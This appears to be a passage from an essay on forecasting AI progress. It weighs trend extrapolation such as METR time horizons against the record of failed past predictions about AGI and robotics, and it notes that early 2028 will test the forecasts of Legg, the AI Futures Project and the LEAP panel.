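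A trend can only predict when AI will reach a given level of performance, and nobody knows which level corresponds to AGI, or even to an automated programmer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call this a huge weakness of forecasts based on METR's time horizons, because it is unclear how long a task an automated coder would need to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough. Similarly, people who watched Deep Blue could have predicted the year of its victory from the steady improvement of chess programs and still have learned almost nothing about when a machine would hold a conversation.

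The trends should outweigh the old failures in forecasts of the next year or two of digital work that someone can check, such as proofs, programs and many freelance projects. The recent record there is good, and the trends measure almost exactly what people want to predict. In forecasts about robots, the old failures should keep most of their weight, because Brooks's cautious dates have held up and the promises still depend heavily on demonstrations in prepared rooms.

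AGI in the purely cognitive sense falls between the two. Recent progress makes a date before 2030 far more plausible than the rule of succession implies, and is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than the LEAP medians. The old failed forecasts are a reason to keep a wide range around any date. Simon overestimated the pace of progress and the researchers of 2024 underestimated it, so a forecaster who had studied only one of those mistakes could easily have made the other.

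The start of 2028 will test several of these forecasts. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, Legg won't have been proven wrong, since he gives that outcome a 35% chance, but he and the AI Futures Project should both lose some credibility relative to the LEAP panel. If it has arrived, the panel will have been wrong by more than twenty years.
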